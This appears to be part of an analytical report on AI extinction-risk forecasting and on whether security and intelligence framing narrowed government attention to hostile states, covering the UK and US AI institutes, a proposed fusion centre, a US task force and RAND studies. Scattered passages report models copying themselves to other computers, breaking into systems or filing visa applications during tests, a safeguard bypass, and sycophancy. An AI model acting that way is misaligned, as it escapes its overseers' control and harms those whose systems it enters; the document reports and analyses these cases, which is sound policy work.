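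Scores on related questions can still show that a forecaster's view of AI is wrong. The olympiad result showed this for people who expected slow progress, and an AI disaster that killed 50 people would show it for those who think AI systems are harmless. Forecasters who want to revise their probability of extinction after such an event have to judge how the event is linked to extinction, and the sceptical and concerned groups disagree about that link.

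### Whether governments should use the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on forecasts of AI extinction risk. A probability can come from past frequencies, as when an astronomer counts craters to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, or from a well-tested theory, such as the physics that predicts an asteroid's path. AI extinction has no past cases and no such theory, which leaves personal judgement. A good forecasting record can be a reason to trust someone's judgement, but superforecasters built their records on events that were much more common and much closer in time.

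Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's intuition does not qualify. They favour measures to address AI risk that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, and oppose those that only a high estimate could justify.

In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds version also mentioned some very unlikely events for comparison, which may account for part of the gap. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably be less affected. But the Forecasting Research Institute did not run the same experiment on them or on the experts, so nobody knows how much the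 form of the question affected the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent or the experts' 3 per cent.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government cannot avoid the question by refusing to name a number. Suppose a safety measure would cost $100 billion and cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, and the government will spend up to $10 million to save a life. The measure is worth buying if it saves at least 10,000 lives on average. With eight billion people alive, that requires a risk of

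10,000 / (0.1 × 8 billion) = 0.00125%

or 1 in 80,000. A government that turns the measure down is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not anyone has written it down. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, makes a related point in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*: without stated probabilities, people in a complicated policy debate find it much harder to see where they disagree.

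The example also shows that the dispute need not change the decision. The superforecasters' estimate is about 300 times the threshold and the experts' is 2,400 times, so both would support the measure. Both groups in the tournament also gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that, with eight billion lives at stake, almost any invented probability would justify almost any expense. The same kind of calculation could be made for dozens of imaginary disasters. The calculation also assumes that the measure would cut the risk by a tenth, which is as hard to establish as the risk itself. The reasoning works best for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better security at AI companies or screening of synthetic DNA, which would also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's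 own test.

Their objection is much stronger for expensive measures. If slowing AI development enough to cut the risk by a tenth cost $100 trillion in lost growth, somewhat less than the world's annual output, the threshold would be 1.25 per cent. The slowdown would be justified at the experts' estimate of 3 per cent but not at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, and no tournament has given a government grounds for choosing between them.

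## Whether threat analysis narrowed attention to hostile states

Forecasters estimate the dangers they are asked about, and some critics believe the security community has been asking about too few. They argue that methods built to study actors with intent lead analysts to look for hostile states and miss accidents, loss of control, concentration of power, and social harms such as discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots.

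The claim that threat analysis narrowed attention to hostile states can mean that other risks received a smaller share of attention or, more strongly, that they were missed. If an institute with 10 people working on misuse and 10 on accidents hires 20 more to work on misuse, the share of staff working on accidents falls from a half to a quarter, but the same 10 people are still doing the same work. The smaller share can be a reason to object to the institute's priorities. Showing that the institute now misses accidents requires evidence that the work on them shrank or failed to keep up with the danger.

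### The critics

Political scientists use "securitization" to mean turning an issue into a matter of security. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that someone with authority presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something valued, usually the state, and argues that it justifies steps outside normal politics, such as secrecy. Securitization succeeds if the audience accepts this argument, whether or not the danger is real.

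Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two ways of talking about AI as a security problem. People who use threat-based language name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional measures. Those who use risk-based language describe conditions that could lead to harm, often without an adversary, and call for precautions and regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk-based language because they think it allows more lasting and cooperative policies.

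*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the AI race with China, argues that security language turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into a yes-or-no question of national survival. It cites Vice President J. D. Vance's warning about hostile foreign adversaries at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and finds the same language in large AI companies' recommendations for the government's AI plan. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that fear of an arms race leads governments to accept lower safety standards. It points out that safety engineers study failures that occur while a system is carrying out its task, rather than the intent behind it. On this view, an analyst who begins by asking who wants to cause harm leaves out most of safety engineering.

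Most of this criticism is about the language of national security, which people can use without training in intelligence analysis. The forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, for example, criticizes the national security framing in *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. Aschenbrenner had been a researcher at OpenAI, not an intelligence analyst.

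### Method, staff and client

If attention has narrowed, the cause might be the method, the people hired, or the political client who asks for the analysis. An organisation could broaden the method by adding a checklist of accidents, or broaden the staff by hiring safety engineers. Neither change would help much if the government wanted analysis only of China.

Intelligence methods can explain only part of any narrowing of attention to hostile states, because most of the borrowed techniques don't need an adversary. Probability words, Brier scores and analysis of competing hypotheses apply equally well to dam failures and espionage. Adversary modelling and red team analysis start with an actor. But forecasters in the tournament that Tetlock's group held in 2022 estimated the risk of extinction from AI whatever the cause, and the British assessment of October 2023 drew on intelligence but also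 covered biased systems and careless use of AI.

Concentration of power does not fit well with the claim that threat analysis narrowed attention to hostile states. Company leaders who used AI to escape all outside control would have both capability and intent, so a threat analyst would know how to study them. Intelligence agencies seldom study such dangers at home, but their mandate explains this better than their method does. Governments set them up to watch foreigners, and laws restrict what they may do to their own country's citizens.

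Former officials may also bring their habits of attention to AI risk. Anne Neuberger, once the NSA's chief risk officer, wrote in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that the United States faces two types of threat, authoritarian competitors and terrorism. In the same essay, she also asks AI companies to teach the government how models fail, giving the example of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answers to please the user. She also discusses extra reviews of the reliability of weapons that act without human approval. The essay therefore covers accidents, although her list of threats omits them.

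Official documents show the client's influence. A White House order from June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a policy of hardening computer systems against "external threats" and protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries. This is modest evidence, since an order on cybersecurity would naturally use such language. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and traces their different approaches to AI to the institutions that govern it. In China, for instance, security policy is closely linked to social stability and control of information.

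Not everyone agrees that politicians have led the change. Leicht noted in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warned about AI but was careful not to suggest that the government should drive its development. When President Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits, while OpenAI stressed the geopolitical ones.

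### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but also spoke of a renewed focus on people who would use AI against Britain.

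*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the shift from safety to security a potentially dangerous narrowing towards harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared studying only misuse to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. The group feared that AI systems might malfunction in water supplies, electricity grids or financial markets without anyone intending harm. It blamed politics, not analytic methods, for the change, saying that governments had come to see technology as national power and that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a partisan issue in the United States.

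The British institute's later work was broader than its name suggests. Its research agenda of May 2025 included autonomous systems, society's resilience and AI's influence on people, alongside cyber, scientific and criminal misuse. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, which had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covered two dangers that do not require a hostile state. It included tests of whether models could copy themselves to other computers, a skill that would matter in a loss of control, and success rates had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. It also reported that a third of the people the institute surveyed had used AI for emotional support in the past year.

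The government removed bias from the institute's priorities, a real loss for anyone who counts discrimination among the main harms of AI. But the evidence contradicts the broader prediction that the institute would stop studying systems that go wrong on their own.

British politicians have also continued to raise the risk of losing control of AI. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published a speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. A speech takes less commitment than a research programme, but this one suggests that the government did not see AI only as a weapon for its enemies.

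The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was to focus first on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess rival countries' AI systems, checking them for hidden backdoors, and to resist foreign regulation of American companies.

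That autumn, the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Besides performance, cost and security, it measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. The centre therefore still studied political slant in a model when it came from a rival state. This is the best example of the narrowing that critics describe, because whether a fault counts as a risk depends on who is behind it.

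The changes to the American and British AI institutes are poor evidence that intelligence methods narrowed attention to hostile states. The American institute's mission changed less than five months after a new president took office, which suggests that the client, the government, caused the change. In Britain, the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser were already on the advisory board of the institute's predecessor in September 2023, before it added "safety" to its name and well over a year before it dropped the word.

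### A fusion centre for AI threats

In July, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposed a fusion centre for AI, an office where agencies combine the secret information each holds. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, used to direct the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that counters weapons of mass destruction.

The proposal followed a confrontation between the US government and Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 officials forced the company to take down its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over a method of bypassing their safeguards, which Anthropic described as a narrow one. The models became available again on 30 June after an agreement. Hersman describes this as a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they went. Securitization theory would class the takedown as an exceptional measure, since officials acted for security reasons without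 an established procedure.

The centre would give companies and agencies a permanent, classified way to share information with each other. Companies need secret intelligence to learn which weapons attackers are trying to build, and agencies need to know what suspicious users are asking the models. Staff with security clearances would test models against classified information, starting with biological risks. Officials could not use what companies shared to punish them, and the centre would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law.

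It deals almost entirely with threats. Its examples of what companies would report include patterns of suspicious users, dangerous prompts and answers, findings about what models can do, and evidence of foreign targeting. None of these clearly covers a model that breaks into a company while trying to finish a test, as several did in the summer of 2026, though a broad reading of "findings about what models can do" might include it.

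Hersman could reply that the centre is a specialist body meant to fill a specific gap, so leaving out other risks isn't neglect. The article says the centre should complement existing work and not try to do everything. The centre would risk narrowing officials' attention if it became the government's main channel for learning about AI risk, because they would then hear about attackers every week but about malfunctions only when someone outside the channel raised them. A reporting category for harmful model behaviour without a malicious user would be easy to add and would largely meet the objection.

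### The American task force

In October 2026 President Trump set up a federal task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. "Super intelligence" is the president's name for AI in general. Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge looks like an especially clear example of threat analysis narrowing attention to hostile states.

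The task force's membership makes a narrow focus on hostile states look less likely. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The president said that the task force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. Clayton's background is in financial regulation, and he formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. His appointment shows that the president trusted him with AI, but gives little indication of whether he brought intelligence methods to the task force.

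The task force's 120 days began when it adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), so its deadline is 12 February 2027. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes the assignment as a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

The same meeting gave a more specific account of what counts as a risk. The task force ordered a study from the president's science advisers, covering three areas:

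- **Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection.** Most of this is likely to concern attackers, although an AI system could also damage a power grid by accident.
- **Biosecurity and dual-use applications.** This concerns misuse, by states or by anyone else.
- **Model control and accountability.** This has room for loss of control and accidents, and for the question of who answers for them.

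Two of the three areas can cover harm without a hostile actor, but such harm seems likely to be a main subject only in the last. Discrimination, lost jobs, dependence on chatbots and concentration of power have no obvious place on the list.

The task force's early work was broader than its chairman's title would suggest, and closer to regulation than to the study of foreign enemies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies against reporting such incidents late or correcting them inadequately. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. A few days later, *The national intelligence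 chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, says the United States should lead in identifying AI threats and safety risks, "especially those posed by adversaries". But Nguyen also worries that AI companies would choose safety measures that are too narrow, covering only self-improvement, cyber and biological or chemical abilities, and how controllable their models are. Nguyen therefore wants a longer list of risks than the task force has adopted, with civil society groups proposing the harms they consider worst, including harm to children and AI agents that violate people's privacy.

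### RAND's studies of extinction and general AI

RAND is a good test of the claim because it works for the Pentagon and a former IARPA director runs it. Two of its 2025 publications cover much more than hostile states.

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and hoped to disprove it. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet, using published research and RAND's own specialists. People are numerous, adaptable and widely spread, which makes extinction very hard to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. The researchers thought nuclear war unlikely to kill everyone, but could not rule out extinction through disease or mass-produced,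 powerful greenhouse gases.

One analysis concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Governments could watch for these well before any catastrophe.

The study refutes the simplest version of the narrowing claim, because no hostile state has to be involved. It also gives some support to a subtler version, because its four requirements assess an AI system's capability and intent, as an analyst would assess an enemy's. An unintended disaster, such as several automated systems damaging the food supply through a shared fault, does not meet the first requirement. Excluding such disasters may be reasonable for extinction, which is so difficult that it might well take persistent effort,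 but it would be a bad way to search for smaller catastrophes.

Mitre and Predd (2025) cover more ground in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They warn that AGI could:

1. give one country a decisive military advantage through new weapons
2. change the economic and social foundations of national strength, and so the balance of power
3. let non-experts make weapons of mass destruction
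4. produce artificial agents that threaten global security themselves
5. make the world unstable while countries compete to build it, and afterwards.

This essay makes an argument without data. Its main advice is to judge any strategy against all five problems at once, because progress on one can make another worse. For example, a government that races to get new weapons first may cause instability and have less time to prevent rogue agents.

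RAND treats loss of control as a problem in its own right. It presents social harm mostly as something that could weaken one country against another, so a change that made people's lives worse in every country equally would get little attention. RAND's security perspective seems to have affected how it describes social harm more than whether it looks at loss of control. Its exercise on rogue AI agents, run the same year, fits that reading, since the scenario had no human attacker.

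### The case for studying hostile states

Defenders of threat analysis can argue that it has focused on hostile states because those states are using AI. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to do most of the work in a 2025 espionage campaign. The British cyber agency has made judgements about such attacks with dates attached, some of which outsiders can check. On biological threats, Hersman cites a benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, but accepts that it measures knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

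Intelligence agencies know things about foreign attackers that nobody else does, but they have no special insight into whether a bank's AI system treats borrowers unfairly. It makes sense for them to study threats and leave other harms to regulators and safety researchers, as long as those groups have the money and access to do the work. Judging whether threat analysis narrowed attention therefore requires looking at all of these institutions together. In Britain, for example, the National Cyber Security Centre's assessments leave out accidents, but the AI Security Institute tests for loss of control.

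The argument from measurement is weaker. Accidents can be measured too. Companies counted and described the occasions in 2026 when their models entered real systems during tests. Some threats, such as a state's secret intentions, are much harder to observe than a malfunction. A danger that is easy to measure is also not necessarily the largest. If governments funded only what they could count, they would neglect concentration of power and the worst forms of loss of control, for which there are few or no cases.

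### What would show cause

The order of events cannot show whether intelligence methods narrowed attention to hostile states, because between 2023 and 2026 models also became far more useful to attackers, the United States changed presidents, and rivalry with China grew. Any of these changes could have led reports on AI to mention adversaries more often, even if nobody from an intelligence agency had worked on them.

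One way to do better is to code risk reports by hazard before and after an organisation hires former intelligence staff. Readers who do not know when a report was written, or by whom, would assign each passage to a category such as hostile states, criminals, accidents, loss of control, concentration of power or social harm. The researchers would then compare the change with the change at a similar organisation that made no such hires. Suppose hostile actors go from 40 to 60 per cent of the text at the organisation that hired, and from 42 to 57 per cent at the other. The effect of hiring would be the difference between the changes:

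(60 − 40) − (57 − 42) = 5 percentage points

A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the new staff's effect at 20 points, although most of that shift was happening everywhere.

Even this could mislead, because an organisation that decides to study China will hire people who know about China. The decision would then have caused both the hiring and the change in the reports. Researchers could check whether the reports began to change before the new staff arrived. They should also measure the amount of work on each hazard, since a hazard's share of the work can fall while the effort spent on it stays steady or grows.

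Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind. The nearest is the one by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the media, using 30 codes. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. Across the texts, "risk" appeared 1,135 times, "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. The table shows some of the combinations:

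| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

"Risk" appeared about three times as often as "threat" overall, more than nine times as often alongside "regulation", and only 1.6 times as often alongside "security". Passages about regulation rarely mentioned an adversary. This fits the idea that the two kinds of language lead to different policies, though a word count cannot show whether the language or the policy comes first.

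The study also found that the language varied by government body. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mainly about risk and regulation, and a 2024 State Department statement used neither kind of security language. Technical organisations tended to present AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. These differences suggest that an institution's role affects its language, which gives some support to the view that the client or the mandate is a cause.

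But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not set out to test the effect of intelligence staff, and they did not compare organisations before and after hiring them. They chose their 25 texts for relevance to security, so the sample cannot show how much attention AI risk gets elsewhere. The two kinds of language they distinguish also don't correspond exactly to hostile actors and accidents, because a calm proposal for regulation might be about stopping terrorists.

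The effect of the method alone would be easier to test. Researchers could give a group of analysts the same description of a new AI system, such as one that manages a city's water supply, and ask them to list the ways it could cause serious harm. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, would first fill in a form on who might attack the system, what they want and what they can do. The others would first fill in a form on how its parts might fail. If the first group listed fewer accidents, researchers could attribute the difference to the form because they had assigned it at random. Repeating the test with people who had never worked in intelligence would show whether the analysts' background made a further difference.
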